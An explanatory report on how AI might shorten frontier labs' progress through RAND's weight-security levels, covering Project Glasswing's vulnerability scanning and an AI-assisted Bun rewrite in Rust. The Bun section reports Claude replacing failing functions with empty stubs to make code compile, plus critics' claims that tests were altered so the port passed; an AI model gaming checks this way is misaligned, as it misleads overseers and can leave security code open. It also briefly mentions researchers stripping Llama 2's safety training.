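# Whether AI can shorten frontier labs' security upgrades

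## What a lab has to build, and what finishing sooner would mean

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its day. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. No lab can yet protect its weights from a leading state that makes stealing them a priority, and the published plans for reaching that level of security take years. The labs' models have begun to do part of a security engineer's job. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, described how someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Whether such models can help a lab become secure sooner depends on what the lab has to build, and in what order.

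### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model is expensive, but running a copy of its weights is cheap. Sella Nevo and five co-authors made this case in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organization RAND that supplied the terms used in most later work on the subject. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. Running the copy takes computing power, which the RAND team priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can also remove the safeguards. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) said that his group at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, had stripped the safety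 training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

A state has reasons beyond money to attack a lab. In late 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards, as Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. A joint official statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread, but an intelligence agency would still want such a tool. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard, mainly considers a future lab that is close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for building their successors than for serving customers. A rival state would want that capability, or want to stop anyone else from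 having it.

The size of model weights makes them easier to defend. Frontier models run to terabytes, and few of the people who use a model need to read the whole file, so a lab can limit access to narrow interfaces and cap how much data leaves. Know-how about training is much harder to protect because someone can pass it on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats that problem separately.

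As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The RAND team did count one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts the team consulted said that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

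### The five security levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at weights, from simple tricks on employees to a military takeover, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. For example, RAND (2024) estimated in its announcement of the results that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a lab's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance. Both estimates assume the lab has only the ordinary defenses of a tech company.

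This work produced five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each by the attackers a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
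| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

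Each level includes everything below it, and each step up is harder than the last. At SL4, the RAND team no longer trusts software at the critical points and wants the protection built into hardware, so a lab cannot reach that level through better code alone. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe the opponent as roughly 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

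RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The requirements may therefore still change for a lab that plans for SL5.

### Where the labs stand

In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the industry at roughly SL3 and says Anthropic has done some SL4 work. Anthropic lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. It also caps outgoing data, but it does so in the network, while SL4 calls for a cap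 in hardware.

The most recent public judgment is a little harsher. The Financial Times reported late in 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House's National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, told the paper that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Gupta. Anthropic had conceded much of this in an August risk report, which said that its protections would not suffice against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

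All of these are personal estimates, accounts from unnamed sources or a company's assessment of itself. The apparent lack of progress between 2025 and 2026 may be due as much to stricter graders as to slow work.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, breaks SL3 into 262 controls that a lab should be able to put in place step by step within six to 12 months. Upgrades beyond SL3 take years.

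### Five kinds of work

A lab that wants to reach a higher security level has five kinds of work to do, and extra work on one cannot make up for neglecting another. RAND stresses that more effort against hackers does nothing to stop a bribed employee or a physical break-in.

Most plans put software and networks first. Hardening them means making them more difficult to break into by fixing flaws, removing access and isolating machines. One example is an audit of all the code a lab runs, including its dependencies, which are the software written by others that its own systems rely on. A leading lab's codebase can reach billions of lines, according to Nevo's 2025 proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

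Access rules determine which people and programs can access the weights. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving each only the access its task needs. A typical job is to reduce the number of people who have any access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

The people who remain on the list need vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes states recruiting insiders and placing applicants in remote jobs under false pretenses, and judges most technology companies' background checks inadequate to stop them. More thorough vetting can include interviewing candidates and their references and verifying what they say.

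Buildings matter because electronic equipment gives off signals that a well-equipped spy can read from outside. The draft SL5 standard calls for shielded construction of the kind used in government rooms for classified material. According to Nevo's proposal, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined, highly capable state.

Hardware and suppliers make up the fifth kind. The standard example is confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated during use, even from the machine's operator. Current AI chips have some of these features. Such features take years to develop, so a lab that wants the rest has to talk to the chipmaker while the chip's design can still change.

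Much of the first two kinds of work is reading and writing code, configurations and permission lists, where a language model is most likely to help. Buildings and chips have to be ordered or begun years before the lab needs them.

### How long the higher levels take

Drawing on expert interviews and the security literature, RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work might take years. It thought seven urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, were feasible within a year. In its view, a lab that has to move up several levels in a few years should identify the slow measures in the upper levels and start them alongside the lower-level ones.

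SecurityWeek, a trade publication, took from the report that some of the necessary measures could take five years. Its examples were chips that can run a model without ever releasing the decrypted weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Ladish had drawn the same number from RAND's shorter interim version and applied it to the research and development. He said he was not well enough informed to know whether it was right, and hoped somebody would prove it wrong. Neither the RAND team's discussion of timing nor these readings of it assume that AI models will do any of the work.

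Nevo returned to the question in 2025 in his sprint proposal, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. He judged that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be "years away" from doing so. He based that estimate on his judgment as the RAND report's lead author, without a detailed schedule. He asked the White House to coordinate agencies over the following two to three years to organize the work, but did not promise SL5 by the end of that period. Small pilot data centers would come before full-scale ones, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He expected AI tools to help both attackers and defenders, but thought attackers would benefit sooner because defenders must evaluate a tool, get approval for it and coordinate before using it on critical systems. His plan includes government research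 into software that rewrites insecure code, but does not move any date earlier as a result.

The only calendar date comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. It wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project page of its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months for the switch. The date is a target, informed by nine months of workshops and research with about 100 engineers and specialists from labs, government and data center companies. The draft standard notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the task force's hosts think it likely that on the default path labs would automate AI research before they reached SL5. Thiergart said in 2025 that the infrastructure effort ought to take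 one to two years and that the field was "probably about three years late". The opening of the draft standard treats automated research as something SL5 has to protect and does not discuss using it to reach SL5 sooner.

All three timetables are for SL5, so the pace of SL4 has to be inferred from its requirements. RAND's list includes hardware-enforced limits on output, a source-code audit of the hardware in staff devices, and confidential computing "when available". A lab could finish the software work for SL4 and still be waiting for its suppliers.

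### The critical path

Some tasks in such a plan can run side by side, while others can't start until earlier ones finish. The longest chain of dependent tasks, which project planners call the critical path, sets the finishing date. Speeding up a task brings that date forward only if the task is on the critical path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab aiming for a high security level starts four tasks on the same day: a code audit, access rules, vetting and construction. AI makes the first two five times faster and doesn't change the pace of the other two.

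| Task | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | 12 | 2.4 |
| Access rules | 9 | 1.8 |
| Staff vetting | 12 | 12 |
| New building | 30 | 30 |
| Finish | month 30 | month 30 |

The lab has cut its total work by more than a quarter, from 63 task-months to 46.2, but it finishes on the same day because the building is still the critical path. The audit already had 18 months of slack, and AI has only added to that.

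Now suppose that after construction, once the machines are installed, the lab must also audit their firmware, the low-level code built into them. This second audit takes six months, so building plus the firmware audit now takes 36 months. With AI the second audit takes 1.2 months and the total falls to 31.2, a saving of 4.8 months or 13 percent. Even if a better model did the firmware audit in an afternoon, the lab would still need 30 months, so AI can save at most a sixth of the schedule here.

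The result is different for a lower target that requires no new building. If the code work takes 18 months, the access rules 12 and the vetting 10, then without AI the lab finishes in month 18, when the code is done. The same fivefold speedup cuts the code work to 3.6 months and the access rules to 2.4, so the lab finishes in month 10, when the vetting is done. That is eight months sooner, or 44 percent. A tenfold speedup would not bring the date any closer, because the vetting would still take 10 months.

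The fivefold figure may overstate AI's speedup even on code. An audit involves triage as well as finding flaws, and somebody has to decide whether each reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. If AI speeds up only half of the 18 months of code work, that half falls from nine months to 1.8 and the other half still takes nine. Code work then takes 10.8 months and again determines when the lab finishes.

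Finishing early on a task with slack still has some value. In the first example, the lab would run audited code from month three instead of month 12, which would make attacks harder for criminals and less capable state groups and free engineers for other work. The lab would remain vulnerable to a top state, which could use any route still open.

AI could matter more under the task force's plan, which separates advance preparation from the switch-on. If a lab already has the shielded buildings, chips and vetted staff ready, only the switch-on remains, and the plan allows six months for it. Much of that work would be configuration, removing access and moving systems onto the isolated network, so a fast model could be working on the tasks that determine the finish date.

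## Auditing dependencies: Project Glasswing

A flaw in any of a frontier lab's dependencies can give an attacker a way in. Project Glasswing is a public example of an AI audit of such code. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation and the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. In June, Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

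The partners scan their own code. Separately, Anthropic ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic says much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure depend on these projects, so for at least one lab, this work is partly an audit of its own dependencies. The company has also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future.

### From scan to installed fix

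Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, but for the open-source projects it published counts for most of the stages between finding a flaw and fixing it.

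The model first scans a project's code and lists crashes and suspected weaknesses, which Anthropic calls candidates because nobody has checked them yet. By May 22 it had listed 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

Next, someone has to reproduce each flaw by making the failure happen again on demand, then triage it. Anthropic engaged six outside security firms for this. If a flaw is real and has no fix yet, a reviewer writes a report for the project's maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202 serious candidates, or 28 percent. Of those, they judged 1,587 real (90.6 percent) and rated 1,094 high or critical (62.4 percent). If the rest held up at the same rate, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

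The maintainers then receive the report privately. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before making the flaw public, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers and had yet to disclose another 827 that reviewers had confirmed. The 530 included 175 that no reviewer had checked. These came from a larger batch that Anthropic sent to maintainers who had asked for raw findings.

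Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws, about 14 percent. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: the reports were still early in their 90-day window, some fixes are released without a public notice and so aren't counted, and the maintainers were overloaded.

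A patch protects nobody until the maintainers release a new version and users install it. Projects release on their own schedules. For example, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, moved a release forward by a few weeks to October 14 after one serious report (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The same version fixed 21 lesser flaws. Installation can take longer. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described patching as "really, really difficult" for many operators of critical infrastructure in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*.

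The text of the May update gives the total number of candidates, but not how many flaws, across all severities, Anthropic had reported or maintainers had patched. Those two counts come from a dashboard Anthropic opened at the same time, as quoted on a security mailing list in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The figures for the steps in between come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard version Anthropic (2026) published on November 2. Percentages are shares of all candidates.

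| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3%) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (7.5%) | 6,009 (15.8%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (6.3%) | 3,635 (9.6%) |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 (0.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |
| Installed by users | no count | no count |

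The reported flaws include many that Anthropic sent out without outside review, so they aren't simply a subset of the confirmed ones. In November, unreviewed findings made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws.

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November, when the 90 days had long passed for everything reported before May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that first batch of 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of it in more than five months. So the early date can't have been the main reason for the low count in May.

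Between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 flaws, about 23 a week. At that rate, patching the 4,458 flaws that had been reported to them but not yet patched would take nearly four years, even if no new reports arrived. Fewer than that need patches, since some of the reports are wrong or describe flaws too trivial to fix, but someone has to read each report to find that out.

### Who checks the findings

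Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step in its process. The firms reviewed about 190 findings a week between May and November. At that pace, they would need almost three years to review the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or sent out. Confirmed flaws were also piling up, with only 1,862 of the 6,009 that the firms judged real sent to maintainers by that route. Anthropic attributed this partly to limited capacity.

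In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers bypass its queue. It scans a project at the maintainers' request and sends them the model's findings without human review, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) described. The reports explain how to reproduce each flaw and sometimes include a fix. The unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline, and Anthropic recommends the service for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong.

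Help Net Security quoted Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away. A working exploit leaves little doubt that a flaw is real, which helps anyone auditing code.

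The experience of curl's maintainers was less happy. On November 5 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, the project's lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he spent several days filing them one by one to spare his team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one report completely wrong. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities, and noted that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as one. The scanner itself had rated 44 of the 45 low, but the maintainers still had to work through all of them to learn which five were vulnerabilities.

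Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right. More often a person had to work out the fix from an overlong report, and 11 of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. The wrong report also suggested a patch, which would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

Anthropic has also put $35 million in Claude credits into a fund for organizations that help maintainers secure their software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits help to the extent that a model can write and test the patches, but they don't directly pay for maintainers' own time.

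### Disputes over the numbers

In April, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the number of flaws that Mozilla had fixed in Firefox extraordinary. By June he was suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". His main objection was that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. A commenter, Chris Drake, replied that without those details Schneier couldn't yet say Mythos was no better, either.

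Anthropic withholds details because they would help attackers while the flaws remain unfixed. It partly answers the complaint by keeping a public ledger that lists a hash for each flaw, a short code computed from the flaw's full description. When the disclosure period ends and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

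Patrick Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, has been checking the ledger since it opened. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to maintainers applying their own projects' rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding.

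The November dashboard has a comparison that looks much better for Claude. Across 1,868 findings, its rating matched the outside firms' exactly in 88.0 percent of cases. The firms gave a high or critical rating to 96 percent of the flaws that Claude had rated that way, although they kept the critical rating for only 170 of the 302 that Claude called critical. In May, the firms had rated only 69 percent of the confirmed flaws as highly as the model had. The difference is probably due to selection. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The company puts serious flaws first, so many that the firms marked down may never have reached the ledger. The May figure covers every serious candidate the firms had assessed, so a lab planning its own triage should use that one. Based on that figure, about three in ten of the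 real flaws that the model flags as serious will turn out to be less serious.

Garrity also questioned the share of findings that Anthropic counts as real, which rose from 90.8 percent in May to 94.2 percent in November. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted about 1,650 ledger entries marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn, against 217 fixed. Anthropic's definitions in *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explain the discrepancy, because a finding counts as a true positive if the flaw exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers will never fix it. The rate can therefore be accurate and still overstate how many reports are useful. On the same page, Anthropic discloses that some totals fell between October and November because many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings.

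The gap between the 217 fixed flaws on the ledger and the 629 patched ones on the dashboard has no such explanation. Anthropic hadn't responded to a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covered Garrity's criticism.

Garrity also argues that real attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered vulnerabilities he credits to Anthropic. This is less reassuring for a lab defending its weights against a state than for a company worried about ordinary criminals, because a flaw that a state exploits quietly won't show up in such a count.

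AISLE, an AI security company, disputes that the work needs a model like Mythos. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its researchers isolated the code behind flaws Anthropic had publicized and gave it to small, cheap models, which recovered much of the same analysis. AISLE acknowledged that this was a narrower test than searching a whole codebase. Commenters discussing *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* thought this limitation undercut the result, since most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. One also counted 18 correct detections out of 18, but false alarms in 12 cases out of 18.

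AISLE then ran small models across an entire codebase. *System Over Model*, AISLE's report on the work, said its tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased, using models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. The tool also reportedly found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a critical reply, pointed out that the follow-up did not claim to have rediscovered Anthropic's other showcase flaw, in OpenBSD, and that AISLE had asked models to reason about exploits but not to build them. In an exchange about the critique, its author added that only one of the small models had spotted the OpenBSD flaw even when shown the code. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE based his defense on public records, citing a UC Berkeley scoreboard that ranked his company first in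 three of eight categories. He conceded that the scoreboard doesn't include private findings.

The FreeBSD result is fairly good evidence that finding flaws is getting cheap for both attackers and defenders, even without Mythos. It doesn't show how many false alarms the small models raise, which would matter more than the price of a scan to a lab short of reviewers.

### When the owner of the code does the fixing

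Most of the delay in the open-source figures comes after a vulnerability is found, while the report waits for maintainers who didn't ask for the work and have other things to do. Firefox is different because Mozilla controls both the code and the release schedule. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla fixed 22 in Firefox 148. After trying an early version of Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 more in Firefox 150, released in April.

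Mozilla thus shipped nearly three times as many fixes in one release as the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had made in response to Anthropic's reports a month later. Mozilla's account, which Schneier quoted, describes a team working around the clock since February. The 271 figure counts only fixes, so it doesn't show how many reports the team had to reject. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. AI's contribution was finding so many so quickly.

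Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in the first three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the companies own the code. The count is Anthropic's own and isn't broken down by severity. SecurityWeek noted that a person still has to approve each fix before it goes into use.

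### What a lab can do on its own

A lab has the source code of its open-source dependencies and controls the machines they run on, so it can write a fix, build its own patched copy and install it without waiting for the maintainers. How soon the lab is protected therefore no longer depends on three of the slowest steps in Glasswing: getting a report to the maintainers, waiting for their patch and waiting for their release. The lab should still report the flaw, but it can do that while installing its own fix.

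A lab still has to reproduce each flaw, decide whether it matters, then write, test and roll out the patch. Deciding should be easier for a lab than for an outside security firm, because the lab only has to ask whether an attacker could reach the flaw in its own setup. The dashboard's public list includes flaws in the office suite LibreOffice, which would matter little on a server that never opens a document. It also includes flaws in runc and Firecracker, programs that isolate other software from the machine it runs on. One of these flaws let a malicious package write files onto the host. A lab that relied on either program to keep untrusted code away from its weights would want that fix the same day.

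A lab defending against a top state, though, has to be careful about which flaws it dismisses. Attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one, and the five low-severity issues in curl might be more dangerous if a team had years to spend on them. A lab that fixes only what looks urgent saves reviewers' time but leaves some of those combinations open.

The bigger problem with a private copy comes later, because the original keeps changing. Stenberg noted that curl merged over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes, in the roughly three weeks that one rewrite in another language took. A private copy left unchanged for those weeks would lack all of those fixes. A lab with a small patch of its own can pull in the new version and reapply the patch, which is much less work than maintaining a rewrite. But if the maintainers have changed the same lines, someone has to rework the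 patch and test it again.

In a hypothetical case, a lab that carries private patches in 400 packages, each with a new version every month, has 400 updates a month to merge. At one hour each, that would occupy two and a half engineers full time. A model could do most of the routine merges, leaving the engineers to work on the ones that break. The lab has to keep merging updates for each package until the maintainers accept a fix and it can go back to the standard version, so the longer the maintainers take, the more merging the lab has to do.

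Private patches also aren't checked by a package's maintainers. The maintainers of curl knew its code well enough to spot that one suggested fix would have created a vulnerability. A lab's engineers won't know hundreds of outside packages that well, so they would need to review AI-written fixes carefully. That review would be slow, which is also a problem for AI-written software more generally.

One of the hypothetical schedules in the previous section assumed that AI speeds up half of a lab's code work, which may be too optimistic for dependencies. Finding flaws has become much faster, but nearly everything that Glasswing's participants describe as slow comes afterward. A lab would probably gain more from hiring more reviewers before it starts scanning than from buying a better scanner.

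Closed software is harder to audit and fix. Firmware in chips, network cards and storage devices usually comes without source code, and devices often reject any version that the vendor hasn't signed. Even looking for flaws can require permission, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorization to research it. A lab that finds a firmware flaw can report it, turn off the affected feature or isolate the device, but the fix has to come from the vendor. Glasswing helps somewhat because its partners include NVIDIA and Broadcom, which make the kind of hardware that labs buy and can use Mythos on their own code. The May update gives no separate count for firmware.

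In the earlier example of a lab that needs a new building, a firmware audit followed 30 months of construction, and AI cut the audit from six months to 1.2. Suppose the AI audit finds a serious flaw that a manual audit would have missed, and the lab won't start operating until the vendor fixes it. If the vendor takes three months, the lab finishes in month 34.2, still ahead of the 36 months it would have needed without AI. If the vendor takes six, the lab finishes in month 37.2, more than a month later than without AI, but it is more secure because the flaw has been fixed.

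## Rewriting code in safer languages: the Bun port to Rust

Patching removes flaws one at a time, and the next version of a program can introduce new ones. Rewriting the program in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, prevents a large class of flaws by default. Engineers have usually avoided such rewrites because they take a long time and delay other work. In May 2026 an engineer at Anthropic used Claude to move Bun, a program of more than half a million lines, into Rust in 11 days.

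### How a memory error becomes a break-in

A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory. In C, C++ and the newer language Zig, the programmer decides when to reserve a block, how much to write into it and when to release it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, doesn't check most of those decisions.

Suppose a server reserves 64 bytes for a username and copies in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who sends 200 bytes overwrites the data stored after the username, which security engineers call an out-of-bounds write. If that data includes the address of the code the server will run next, the visitor can replace it with another address and take control of the server, with all its permissions.

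In a use-after-free, the program frees a block of memory but keeps its address. The attacker then sends data that lands in the same block, and when the program returns to the old address, it treats the attacker's data as its own. Reading past the end of a block can also help an attacker by revealing encryption keys or the layout of memory. These errors are most dangerous in a program that takes requests from outside and can also read the weights.

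The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each block of memory. It adds code that frees the block when the owner is finished with it, and it rejects a program that could use the block afterward. Rust also checks lengths while the program runs and stops it before it writes past the end of a block. An attacker might still crash the server that way, but couldn't take it over.

The compiler can't check some necessary operations, such as calling a library written in C. Rust allows them in code that the programmer marks "unsafe". *KaPilot* (2026), a paper on verifying such code, describes the marking as transferring responsibility from the compiler to the programmer. A mistake in unsafe code can bring back the same memory errors.

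Rust does not prevent a program from checking the wrong permission, or an administrator from installing it with a default password. Two of the programs in which Mythos Preview found flaws, runc and Firecracker, were already written in memory-safe languages (Go and Rust, respectively).

### Eleven days in May

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun, so in porting it to Rust the lab was rewriting one of its own dependencies. Most public information about the port comes from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic and did much of the port with a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he has an interest in the result.

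He left Zig because memory errors kept appearing, even though the team already ran a memory checker on every change and tested Bun with random inputs around the clock. He estimated that a port by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could fix nothing else, so the team would never have done it.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Claude then went through every data field in the program to work out how long its memory had to last, information that the Rust compiler requires but that isn't written out in Zig code. After a trial on three files, Sumner started porting all 1,448.

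He ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days. Each was a scripted loop that handed tasks to many copies of Claude, up to 64 at once. One copy wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writing copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Copies of Claude that shared a workspace kept undoing each other's unfinished work until Sumner banned the commands that caused it. The completed draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors. When told to get everything to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the stubs stopped within hours. Stubs like these could be disastrous in security code, because an empty permission check still compiles and might let everyone in.

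The model usage up to the merge, when the new code replaced the old in the main codebase, would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

### Checking that the new program did the same job

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On May 14, the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port after confirming that the tests were really running.

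He says nobody skipped or deleted a test. Critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* complained that some tests had been altered so the Rust version would pass, which a count of skipped and deleted tests wouldn't show.

Even an untouched test suite is a limited security check, because it covers what Bun's users need, while an attacker looks for inputs that no user would send. Code that compiles can also be unsafe. In one case the reviewing copies caught, the new Rust code freed a block of memory that a C library was still using, which would have led to a use-after-free. The code compiled because the compiler couldn't check what the library was doing.

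After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic scanning tool and fed random inputs to every part of Bun that interprets text. After 100 billion runs, the random testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Miri, a checker the team added around the time of the merge, helped expose a serious fault in how Bun's code shared memory, according to *2026 W20* (2026), an unofficial summary of the project's changes.

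### What stayed unsafe and what broke

In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust (3.5 percent) were inside unsafe blocks. Most of the blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library. Sumner expects the share to fall as the team tidies the code, but not to zero, because Bun will keep using large C and C++ libraries, including the one that runs the JavaScript. The port also replaced only Bun's Zig code, leaving the C++ that had made up about a fifth of Bun's own code.

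In the Zig version of Bun, a memory error could be anywhere in half a million lines. In the Rust version, an auditor can search for "unsafe" and start with 27,000 lines. The auditor will also have to read some of the code around each unsafe block, since a mistake there can break an assumption the block relies on. Piirainen therefore seems too harsh in arguing, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the rewrite failed to deliver the memory safety that was its stated purpose.

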